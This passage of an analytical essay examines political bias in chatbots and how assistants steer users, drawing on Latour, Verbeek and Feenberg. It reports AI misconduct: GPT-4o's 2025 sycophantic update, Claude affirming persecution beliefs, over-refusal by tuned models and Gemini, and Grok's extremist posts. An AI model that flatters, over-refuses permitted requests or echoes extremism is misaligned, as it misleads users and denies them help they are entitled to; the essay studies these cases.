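OpenAI's bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Its older models scored as high as 0.138, and OpenAI says its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative prompts did. This fits the idea that a model's political lean and its readiness to agree with the user reinforce each other, though OpenAI did not test that explanation.

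The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That total includes answers on nonpolitical subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets. If one answer in a hundred were about politics, nearly 1% of the political answers could show signs of bias under this estimate, and the share could be higher if politics came up less often.

Anthropic tests whether a model treats opposing political positions alike by giving it pairs of prompts that ask for help with the same topic from each side. It has reported some assessment of bias for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, and later automated the paired-prompt test to cover thousands of prompts. Fortune (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic and OpenAI have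 since released newer models.

Grok scored high on Anthropic's test, yet users in the Stanford study saw xAI's models as the second most slanted. The studies used different versions of Grok and measured different things. A model can help a socialist and a libertarian equally well and still lean left when someone asks a neutral question. That model would get full marks on Anthropic's test, but users in the Stanford study would see a slant.

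Both companies use models as graders, and the graders do not always agree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes prompt pairs that Claude marked down as uneven and suggests that Claude gave more weight than GPT-5 did to whether the two answers matched in substance and quality of presentation. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) examined the problem more generally by having several models rate how strongly texts support or oppose particular values. The models disagreed at a rate of 48% even about whether a text supported or opposed a value. The rate fell to 29% when they ranked texts against each other, which is a reason to prefer comparisons to absolute scores. Political bias is not the same as the values in that experiment, but a single model's grade still needs checking against human judgments.

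Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic admits there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the user study, makes a similar complaint about the Trump administration's 2025 order against ideological bias in AI. Each company has therefore had to pick a definition, and each definition is a view about what political fairness requires. OpenAI's list of faults implies that a good answer to a political question expresses no opinion, a standard that many teachers and judges would accept but a newspaper columnist would not.

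### Training texts, raters and instructions

Ceron and colleagues examined training texts as a possible source of models' political lean. They sampled documents from the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 in the pretraining data. For OLMo 3, it was higher in the example conversations (6.28) and the preference data (4.46), although both contained a smaller share of political material.

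Across eight policy issues, the opinions in the data and the models' own answers had an average correlation of 0.88. OLMo 3's base model already favored the same side as its tuned versions. On this evidence, tuning made an existing lean somewhat stronger.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pretraining datasets are so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably match another model's data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues accept that they haven't shown causation, and OLMo 3 is the only one of the three for which they could follow every stage. They also used language models to sort the documents. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning, which would exaggerate the imbalance. However, when Ceron and colleagues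 checked their classifier against human labels, they found that it tended to miss left-leaning articles. They also found the same imbalance in pretraining data when they counted the news outlets that the documents came from, which required no model.

This account of domestic politics seems to conflict with Bladon and Bent's finding that base models are nearly neutral between countries, though both could be right. The web contains many arguments in English about welfare and immigration, but perhaps no consistent view on whether China or Australia is more likely to be in the right over an airspace violation. If so, a model can pick up a lean on welfare from web text, but not a lean toward China, which has to come from somewhere else. The two teams also questioned the models differently, and base models answer direct questions badly under any method.

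The raters are an obvious possible source of any skew that tuning adds. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the workers described in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and had college degrees. Almost none of them were over 65, and people over 65 are among the groups whose views the models match worst. But the base models, which were trained without raters, also matched older people badly. OpenAI has also not published who rated the answers for its commercial models.

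A reward model trained to favor true statements can acquire a political lean even when raters express no political preference. In 2024, Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on datasets that separate true statements from false ones, and the models tended to give higher scores to left-leaning political statements. The effect was strongest on subjects such as climate and labor unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. The evidence may favor the left on some of these subjects, or true statements in such datasets may share a style with left-leaning ones.

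Written instructions are the only clearly deliberate influence on a model's political slant. According to Fortune, Anthropic rewrote Claude's system prompt to tell the model to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terms. The prompt also asks Claude to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a view so well that its supporters would accept the description. In training, Anthropic has also used character traits that support even-handedness. The instructions work against a political lean, which suggests that the company did not want one.

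Sakhawat and colleagues found that closed models, which companies offer only as a service, score as markedly more culturally progressive than models that anyone can download. Closed models may receive more tuning, but they also tend to be larger and have different training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference causes the gap.

The evidence therefore best supports a mixed account. The lean on American party politics is probably already present in the pretraining texts, and tuning strengthens it in some models. Tuning appears to create the lean on conflicts between countries, at least in Qwen. Bladon and Bent treat everything after pretraining as a single step, so they can't tell whether Qwen's preference came from its raters, its example conversations or an instruction that someone at Alibaba wrote.

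### Whether the skew is an embedded value

Musk promotes Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles". But The Decoder reports that in the *Post*'s test, Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. Grok also leans against its owner's stated wishes, and The Decoder thinks it probably learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their answers.

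These cases count against the neutrality thesis because the lean exists before any user decides what to do with the model, and everyone who asks the same question encounters it. They also fit Winner's view that a technology can favor one side without anyone planning it. They are harder to reconcile with van de Poel's stricter account, on which Arya embodies neither conservatism nor any other political value, even though its lean is what a conservative customer would most want to know about.

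Westwood and his coauthors found that instructing models to take a neutral stance made their answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans, and users rated the neutral answers as better. If one sentence can change the slant, then the slant depends on both the model and its instructions, and a bank that writes its own system prompt may give its customers answers with a different political slant from ChatGPT's. This fits van de Poel's advice to look at the whole system better than it fits the idea that values are fixed in a model's parameters.

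Prompts also have limited effect. When Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as members of a particular group, most models came somewhat closer to that group, but the differences between groups did not disappear. Zhang and colleagues found that simple prompts could adjust some values, while others needed further training. A prompt asking for neutrality may change only the tone. Harrison reports that the neutral answers used more words such as "balance" and "complex", and that this sort of caution can favor the status quo, which is itself a political position.

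Most people never write a neutrality prompt, so they get the default version. The company chooses that default and now knows that a sentence of instructions can make it less slanted. The company may still have good reasons to leave the sentence out, for example if it makes answers about settled facts evasive. But once the company has measured the slant and decided to keep it, the slant is harder to call unintended, as with the chatbot's flattery.

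## How an assistant's answers steer the people who use it

Opinion tests show which way a model leans, which matters mostly because users may come to lean the same way. The founders of the study of scripts and mediation used lamps, doors and seat belts to explain how designs lead people to act.

### A lamp for docile users

Akrich worked out the idea in a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). One of her main cases is a solar lighting kit that a French government agency promoted for poor countries, partly to create a market for French solar cells. The kit had a panel, a battery and a lamp. Its designers wanted it to work in all circumstances, so they protected it from its users by fixing the length of the wires, choosing sealed batteries and non-standard plugs, and leaving out a separate switch, where someone might tamper with the circuit. The contractor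 who installed the kits forbade users to call a local electrician when a kit broke down, and said he would come himself twice a year.

In African homes the lighting kit's wires often didn't suit the size of the room, and markets outside the capital didn't sell the right batteries or tubes. The only switch was on the lamp itself, usually out of reach. Akrich concluded that the kit suited only a "docile user". She saw that the plugs mattered only after she left Paris and compared the user the designers had imagined with the people she met. She recommends this comparison as the way to find a script. Someone who reads only a company's published principles for its assistant can't make this comparison, and so could overlook important details as Akrich did in Paris.

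In French Polynesia, solar kits had a control device that cut the current when the battery ran low. Users called the electrician every time the device interrupted their evening television. He grew tired of this and installed a fused circuit alongside it, so that they could bypass the device and wait until morning to call him.

### Doors, seat belts and speed bumps

*Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour, 1992), a chapter of the same collection, describes a building in Paris where visitors leave the door open in winter. The staff could train every visitor to close it, or delegate the job to a porter or a mechanical door closer. Latour suggests seeing what a device does by imagining what people would have to do without it.

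The door closer also requires something of people in return, which Latour calls prescription and regards as the moral side of machines. A closer with a strong spring slams the door in the faces of visitors who don't know about it. A hydraulic one shuts the door gently, but opening it takes some strength, and neither his little nephews nor his grandmother could get in unaided.

Latour's seat belt example shows how a design develops through conflict. The designers' program of action is that nobody drives without a belt, and any conflicting plan is an antiprogram. Latour's car flashed a light and sounded an alarm, and one morning he held out for twenty seconds before buckling up. He then imagines a car that won't start until the driver buckles up, and a driver who has a mechanic disconnect the sensor. The engineers respond with a belt that closes around the driver along with the door. "I cannot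 be bad anymore," Latour writes, and his obedience is then no evidence of his character. Speed bumps work similarly. According to FutureLearn, they change the driver's goal from not endangering people to protecting the car's suspension.

### Moral decisions

In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek (2006) treats scripts as the part of mediation that concerns action. A design invites some actions and inhibits others. The other part concerns perception, where a technology amplifies some aspects of the world and reduces others. An infrared camera, for example, loses most of what the eye sees in a tree but can show whether the tree is healthy.

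Verbeek's main moral example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. A scan makes it easy to measure the thickness of the fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. It therefore presents the fetus in terms of health and disease, and its birth as something the parents could prevent. They may have had no decision to make before the scan, but afterward even doing nothing is a choice. In *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (2008), Verbeek argues that technologies help constitute moral subjectivity, meaning that they help form both the options and the person who chooses between them.

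Designers don't fully control these effects. The telephone began as equipment for people who were hard of hearing, and it changed social life only because people used it for something else.

### Four behaviors of assistants

These ideas give the following picture of four things that assistants commonly do:

| Behavior | Role of the user | Delegated task | How users resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Possible wrongdoer | Deciding whom to help, as a pharmacist does | Rewording, explaining, going elsewhere |
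| Adding a warning | Someone who may not know the risk | Informing, as a leaflet does | Skipping it, asking for a plain answer |
| Referring to a professional | Client who can reach and pay one | Sorting cases, as a receptionist does | Saying they have no one to ask |
| Agreeing | Good judge of their own affairs | Reassuring, as a friend does | Asking for criticism |

A company that refuses some requests has the same difficulty as the designers of the lighting kit. It usually can't tell a nurse from a poisoner, so restrictions meant for the worst users fall on everyone. Some people deceive the model to get past a refusal, which is an antiprogram in Latour's sense, and developers respond with more training or stricter filters. Other resistance corrects a mistake. The small models that Chehbouni and colleagues tuned refused many safe requests that mentioned African Americans, and a user who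 rewords such a request is only asking for what the designers meant to provide. A hospital can also stand between the maker and the users, as the Polynesian electrician did. It can relax a rule that is too strict for its users by explaining in a system prompt that they are clinicians.

Warnings leave the decision to the user, but they may lose their effect with repetition. Latour thought that people stop noticing signs and that others then add stronger devices. If he is right, users who see a caution at the end of every medical answer will pay little attention to the one that matters. Warnings can also shift blame to the user. Akrich writes that designs contain a "geography of responsibilities", and a company whose assistant gave a warning can later say that the user knew the risk.

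Referring a user to a professional hands the task back to people, which is often sensible because a doctor can examine a patient. But the referral works only if the user has money, time and a doctor within reach. Someone who lacks these cannot follow the advice, just as Latour's grandmother could not open a heavy door without help.

Users are least likely to resist an assistant when it agrees with them. Akrich and Latour use the term "subscription" for people's acceptance of the role that a design gives them. They add that when everything runs smoothly, nobody can distinguish what the design prescribes from what people would have done anyway, and that only a crisis makes the difference visible. OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering model in 2025 was such a crisis. Before that, a user whose business plan the model praised had no reason to suspect that its design was steering them.

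### Evidence that answers change opinions

Experiments are needed to show whether an assistant steers people in the ways this vocabulary describes. In an early one, published in 2023 as *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions as they typed from GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, which the researchers had set up to favor one side. People who received these suggestions were about twice as likely to argue for the favored side as those who wrote alone, and their answers to a survey afterwards also shifted toward that side.

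The survey suggests that at least some participants came to hold the suggested view, or thought they did, rather than just accepting sentences they didn't believe because they were in a hurry. Most did not notice that the suggestions had a slant. In Verbeek's terms, the suggestions invited one argument and left the writer to make the other without help. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers chose the slant deliberately and picked a subject on which many people have no firm view.

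Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran much larger experiments on conversation in 2025, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. They measured how much people agreed with a political statement after talking to a model, and compared the results with those of a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion about 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and instructions about how to argue raised it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

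In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Donations are a better measure of influence than survey answers because donors give up real money.

In all these studies, someone had set the model to argue for a position, so the studies are good evidence of how a company or its business customers could use an assistant to persuade people. Most people who ask an assistant about a quarrel or a rash are talking to a model that has not been told to persuade them, and the effect of its answers on them is harder to measure.

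### Evidence from ordinary conversations

For Anthropic's study *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang and colleagues started with about 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that involved subjective matters and used a Claude model to identify 3,307 different values in Claude's answers. The most common included helpfulness and professionalism, but some values depended on the subject. When people asked for romantic advice, for example, Claude tended to bring up healthy boundaries and mutual respect.

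This is close to what Verbeek calls amplification. Advice about boundaries presents a quarrel in terms of what each person may expect of the other, much as a scan presents a fetus in terms of health and disease. If the son with the unpaid loan picked up the same vocabulary, he might begin to see patience with his father as weakness.

The study also classified how Claude responded to the values that users expressed. Claude strongly supported them in 28.2% of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. Much of the strong support is harmless, since most people who want help with a cover letter, for example, have values that don't call for resistance. The figures describe only what Claude wrote, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

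The 2026 study, *Who's in Charge?* by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, asked more directly whether conversations could weaken users' own judgment. The researchers used a Claude model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of harm, and the last column converts their rates for severe cases:

| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | Per million conversations |
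|---|---|---|
| The user's beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | about 770 |
| The user's value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | about 480 |
| The user's actions | 1 in 6,000 | about 170 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it gave a firm moral verdict on a partner or relative, or wrote a complete personal message that the user apparently sent unchanged. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in conversations about technical work.

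These figures measure potential, because the researchers saw the conversations but usually not what users did next. A company was also studying its own product, with its own model as the judge. But it is hard to attribute to self-interest the finding that users rated conversations with more of this potential higher than others. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the advice and regretted it, but stayed high when users appeared to have adopted a false belief.

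Preference tuning can reward misleading answers, because users who approve of them give the same signal as users whom an answer has helped. Two studies with 1,604 people, reported by Myra Cheng and colleagues in 2025, support this. Some participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

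### How an assistant differs from a speed bump

Comparing an assistant to a speed bump needs some care. A speed bump is the same for every driver, whether they are learning, drunk or driving an ambulance, while an assistant may give two people different answers to the same question, and either of them can ask it why.

One difference is that assistants work through language. Verbeek says that scripts affect people as material things, not as signs. A traffic sign slows drivers because of what it means, whereas a plastic cup ends up in the bin because it can't survive repeated washing. By that standard, an assistant's warning has no script, because it is a sign. A refusal also consists of words, but it withholds information whether or not the user finds it convincing, much as a locked door keeps people out. The idea of a script therefore fits refusals best, while agreement and emphasis are better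 understood as mediation of perception.

Latour is less strict about words. He describes a range of ways to slow traffic, from drivers' self-discipline through road signs to the speed bump, and says engineers are good at moving along it. He once slowed down for a road worker waving a red flag, then realized it was a machine. A road engineer chooses a point on this range before any driver arrives, while an assistant can cover much of it in one conversation by giving reasons, then a warning, then a refusal.

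Answers also vary because written principles leave some cases open. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, describes how a model may ask a question, answer tentatively, refuse or offer something more limited when a request is unclear or when being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm. Each of these responses is an interpretation of the principles, and a choice made early in a conversation limits what makes sense later. Anyone describing an assistant's script therefore has to sample many answers and report how often each kind of response occurs.

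A test's result can also depend on whose answers it examines. Many tests use a fixed collection of answers instead of those the model writes itself. Razeghi shows that the two results can differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any group of answers. If this distance is 0.3, a fault found in 2% of the collected answers could occur in up to 32% of answers in actual use. The real gap may be small, but a good result on collected answers is weak evidence about steering if the model writes quite different ones.

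When an assistant gives reasons for an objection, the user can reply that it rests on a misunderstanding and sometimes get a better answer. This makes the assistant's rules easier to contest than a speed bump. Giving reasons also lets the assistant influence the user in a way a speed bump can't, and Hackenburg's comparison of conversations with written messages suggests that the exchange itself adds to this influence.

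### Delegating judgment

The people who install a speed bump have already decided how fast cars should go, but nobody at an AI company has decided whether a particular user should forgive a friend. When the user asks the assistant that question, the company has delegated something closer to judgment, which involves deciding which considerations matter in this case and how much.

Latour compares a door's hinge with its porter. Once a carpenter has fitted a hinge, it needs only some oil. A porter needs supervision for as long as he has the job, because one who has been reliable for two months may still fail on the sixty-second day. An assistant resembles the hinge in that the company installs it once and millions of people then use the same one, but it also handles cases nobody foresaw, and its trained behavior can be unstable. The company therefore needs to keep supervising it after release,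 as it would a porter.

Users also delegate. Someone who asks an assistant for a verdict on their partner is handing over a decision about their own life, which drivers don't do with speed bumps. This may be reasonable, as asking a wise friend can be. It becomes worrying when users stop forming their own views, a pattern Sharma and colleagues tried to detect.

People also refuse to delegate. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) showed 21 Korean Christians four imaginary designs for AI systems that would assist with prayer. Participants most valued authenticity, meaning a genuine connection to the divine, and they often felt that AI reduced it, especially when the system led too much. The researchers conclude that designers should accept non-use as a legitimate choice. The sample was small and nobody used a working system, so the study doesn't show how many believers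 feel this way. It does identify a reason for refusing that is unrelated to the quality of the answers, since even an excellent prayer would be wrong if the point was for the person to pray it. The same may be true of apologies, which probably made up some of the personal messages that Claude composed in full.

### Who is responsible

Pitt suspected that people who deny the neutrality of technology want to escape responsibility, and Latour's work gives that suspicion some support. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Pandora's Hope*, Latour writes of the gun and the gunman that "Responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants". An actant is anything that acts, human or not. But a gun can't apologize, pay compensation or do better next time, so nobody bears the blame assigned to it. The same happens when a company explains a harmful answer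 by saying that the model decided to give it.

Latour's claim is easier to defend as a claim about causes. He points out that flying takes airports, planes, launch pads and ticket counters as well as a pilot, and that no single part flies on its own. Likewise, a full explanation of a shooting needs the gun as well as the person. An inquiry can accept that explanation and still hold only people to account.

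Contrary to what Pitt feared, Verbeek concludes that if designs shape what people do, designers are doing "ethics by other means" and have to answer for how their products influence people, as well as for what the products are for and how well they work. He admits that a design alone doesn't determine its effects, because these also depend on unpredictable use. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2021) similarly holds that everyone involved in designing and using a technology has some say in its moral significance. With assistants, the company has far more say than a user, because a user can reword a question but the company can change the answers everybody gets.

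Akrich's method also helps identify whom designers were trying to satisfy. When the lighting kits failed, the manufacturers said that people had misused them, while those who spoke for the users blamed the design. Akrich noticed that the manufacturers had little interest in the users, since their real customers were the donating agency and the governments that received the gift. Companies that sell assistants pay attention to users, who rate answers and can cancel subscriptions, but they hear much less from the people the answers are about. The father in the case of the unpaid loan had no chance to give his side, nor did the partners and relatives on whom Claude passed judgment.

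## Company interests in model behavior, and public pressure to change it

Feenberg's theory explains why managers control the design of a technology and how people outside a firm sometimes force a redesign anyway. He developed it from cases such as factories, boilers and telephone networks. Disputes over ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since 2024 are a chance to check whether it also describes AI companies.

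### Why managers decide

Feenberg starts from a finding in the sociology of technology that engineers can usually solve a problem in more than one way. One of Feenberg's examples is the early bicycle. Sportsmen wanted a high front wheel because it was fast, while two equal wheels, which were more stable, better suited people who needed transportation. Both designs were in use for years. The choice between them depended on what people at the time thought a bicycle was for, even though the safer design now looks like the natural endpoint.

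When engineering allows several designs, social interests help decide between them, and a technical code records the result. People then forget that anyone made a choice. In a reply to *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, a critical essay by the political philosopher Doppelt, Feenberg gives the example of a safety standard for car tires. The standard embodies the value of life, but hardly anyone thinks about it until manufacturers violate it on a large scale.

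In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg uses "operational autonomy" to mean managers' freedom to make such choices without consulting the people they affect. A public school has to answer to the government for education, whereas a firm's owners usually leave its managers alone as long as they meet financial targets. Managers can then choose designs that preserve their own control, such as the assembly line, which sets the pace of work and reduces the need for skilled workers. Feenberg agrees with Marx that competition compels managers to act this way or go out of business, whatever their motives. He also blames corporate control of the internet for a series of inventions that collect personal data.

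The choices can look neutral. Feenberg calls a system formally biased if it applies the same rational rules to everyone but still favors one group because of how people designed it or where they introduced it. An exam that every pupil sits under the same conditions would be formally biased if its questions assumed one group's upbringing. Open prejudice, by contrast, treats people unequally from the start. In *Mediation is Message*, Feenberg argues that the Frankfurt School, a circle of social theorists that included Marcuse, saw that technical progress and domination had advanced together but never developed the concepts to explain this.

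The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answers may be formally biased in this sense, even if no one at the company prefers flattery. Any user can press it, but it records approval at the moment of reading, which favors pleasant answers, and it records nothing from the people the answers are about. Pleasant answers also benefit the company, because pleased users are more likely to come back.

### Boilers, terminals and drug trials

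The sociologist Max Weber used "rationalization" to mean the spread of calculation and control through society, which he expected to end in an "iron cage" of bureaucracy. Feenberg thinks technical systems can become more rational and more democratic at the same time, and he chose the phrase "democratic rationalization" to contradict Weber.

The steamboat boilers show how long this can take. The city of Philadelphia consulted experts after several deadly explosions in 1816, and in 1837 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society there, gave Congress a detailed study with recommendations. Congress took another 15 years to pass an effective law, after which the accident rate fell dramatically. Ticket sales in the meantime were a poor guide to what people wanted. Owners took the growing number of passengers as a vote of confidence, but many passengers had no good alternative in a country with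 few paved roads, and politicians were winning votes by demanding safer boats.

Feenberg's second case is the Minitel, a small terminal that let French households look things up in databases over the telephone network. The telephone company feared that people would reject anything like office equipment, so it made the terminal look like an accessory to the phone. Some users concluded that they should be able to talk to each other on it. The engineers had not planned for anonymous chat, but many people used the terminal mainly for that, in search of amusement, company and sex.

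In the AIDS case, patients came into conflict with doctors over access to experimental drugs. Medical researchers limited drug trials to the statistical minimum number of participants, gave some of them placebos, and excluded people who had already been in other trials. Regulators also restricted access to experimental drugs to protect patients from false hopes and exploitation. Patients with an incurable disease wanted to try unproven drugs anyway, and many were already organized through the gay rights movement. According to Doppelt, Feenberg justifies their demand by appealing to medicine's own duty to care for people it cannot cure. The activists had some success in widening access and changing the design of trials. Feenberg still thinks the main purpose of an experiment is knowledge, but he believes researchers can design experiments that also serve the patients in them.

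More generally, he argues that a good design can satisfy several demands at once, whereas in economic exchange more of one thing means less of another. The electric car, for instance, meets the demands of both environmentalists and commuters. He also points out that opponents of reform tend to exaggerate its cost. In 1844 British factory owners predicted economic disaster if Parliament restricted child labor. Parliament restricted it anyway, industry adapted, and nobody now wants to return to the old system to lower prices.

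### Four tests of democratic rationalization

Feenberg doesn't supply a checklist, but his definitions and examples support four tests:

- The people whom the technology affects start the change. Feenberg would welcome a good reform from above, but he thinks such reforms are uncommon and that full democratization involves some public process.
- The design changes. Unions in Germany and Scandinavia won a say in how companies managed their factories, and Feenberg found the results disappointing because technical codes stayed much the same.
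- The new design serves a wider range of interests than the old one.
- The change lasts long enough for people to treat it as normal.

His cases do not all pass equally well. The boiler laws changed the design permanently and protected passengers, but experts and politicians brought about much of the change. Minitel users clearly started the change in their network, which ran until 2012, though it is debatable whether chat rooms served a wider range of interests. The AIDS activists' case most plausibly passes all four tests.

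### OpenAI withdraws a flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that this behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

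OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and decides how much each counts. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

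A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are

honest: 1.0 × (1 − w) + 0.2 × w = 1.0 − 0.8w

flattering: 0.7 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.7 + 0.2w

The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.3. At 0.2 it scores 0.84 and the flattering answer 0.74, but at 0.4 it scores 0.68 and the flattering answer 0.78. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights. In this example, a company can keep honesty as its most important goal, with 60% of the weight, and still train a model to flatter. With a low β, the penalty setting that can turn a 60–40 split into 98–2, training would strongly favor the flattering answer.

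Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Managers chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. The steamboat owners had made much the same mistake when they assumed that passengers approved of their boilers because they kept buying tickets.

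OpenAI says user feedback helped alert it to ChatGPT's flattery after the release, but users' ratings had also helped to produce that flattery. Unlike someone who only gives a rating, someone who complains can explain what is wrong. Feenberg expects public pressure to work through such complaints, with people describing a harm in ordinary words and experts translating it into a specification. The complaint that ChatGPT had become a flatterer led OpenAI to add tests for sycophancy, the technical term for this behavior, to its pre-release checks.

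Restoring an old model is not much of a redesign, but OpenAI also promised to change its launch procedure. It said it would block launches over problems of personality, reliability and deception even when the measurements looked good, invite some users to try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes. If OpenAI keeps to this, a check for flattery could become a condition of releasing a model, much as safety valves became part of steamboat boilers. The change would serve people hurt by bad advice as well as those who enjoy praise. But unlike steamboat owners, who had to obey a law, OpenAI wrote its own rule and can drop it.

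OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, went further and said that the company was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behavior. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight than momentary approval. That could correct the calculation above, but a user can be satisfied with a false belief for a long time.

### GPT-4o returns, and then goes

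OpenAI replaced its older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that there was no transition period, so people lost GPT-4o as soon as GPT-5 reached their accounts. Many complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, when he answered questions on Reddit. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes how quickly the company reversed its decision. Within days Altman had promised to bring the model back for subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". He also promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever withdrew it.

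This protest passes the first test more clearly than the one in April, because users had a specific demand and OpenAI changed its plan to meet it. The demand was less obviously in the public interest. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*, OpenAI restored the old model only for paying users, and Altman said that people's attachment to it made him uneasy. The restored version was not the April update, but it came from the same line of models, and some of its appeal was its warmth.

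On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said that users had wanted the model back because they liked its style and needed time to move some of their work, such as brainstorming, to a newer one. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendly tone and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

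That percentage makes the demand look smaller than it was. If it refers to all of ChatGPT's users, it includes everyone with a free account, who could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, and 0.1% of that is half a million people. Some of them protested again, objecting partly to the newer model's comparatively cold personality (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This time OpenAI did not give way. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms the retirement, although software developers could still use the model through a paid service.

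The restored access therefore lasted about six months. The tone settings are more likely to last because they don't depend on one model. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, which it said the protest had helped to shape, from ChatGPT on March 11, less than a month after it removed GPT-4o. But the evidence that users caused these settings is OpenAI's own account, which it gave while explaining why users no longer needed what they had asked for.

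In April people protested against a model that was too agreeable, and in August against one that was too cold. The two protests are compatible if warmth and flattery are different things. A good teacher can be kind about a weak essay without calling it excellent, and a model that did the same would be the sort of solution Feenberg looks for. Letting each user adjust the warmth is easier, but it may let the people most vulnerable to flattery choose more of it.

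### Google's images of people

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it drew historical figures with an implausible mix of races. Requests for German soldiers of 1943 produced Black and Asian people in uniform, and the model sometimes refused to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22 while it worked on the problem. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that developers had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where that was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than they intended.

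Image generators that learn from the web tend to draw doctors and executives as white men. Google's tuning was meant to serve people whom that default left out, a purpose Feenberg would recognize. Users who wanted accurate history also had a legitimate complaint, although some of the loudest critics were conservative commentators who saw deliberate hostility to white people. Raghavan's explanation implied a design that could satisfy both groups, in which a request for football players would produce a variety of people and a request for a white veterinarian would produce one.

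The pause alone would fail the third test, because it stopped everyone from generating images of people. Google restored the feature in late August 2024 with a newer model, first for paying users. If that model follows Raghavan's distinction, the episode passes the test about wider interests better than the return of GPT-4o does. It is less clear that the people most affected started it.

### Grok's posts and pictures

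Grok answers people publicly on X, Musk's social network. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt and started publishing the prompt, a small but useful change that let outsiders see what the company was telling the model. In July, after xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologized. It said that faulty code had made Grok copy the tone of X users' posts, including extremist ones, for about 16 hours. Musk himself said Grok had been too eager to please.

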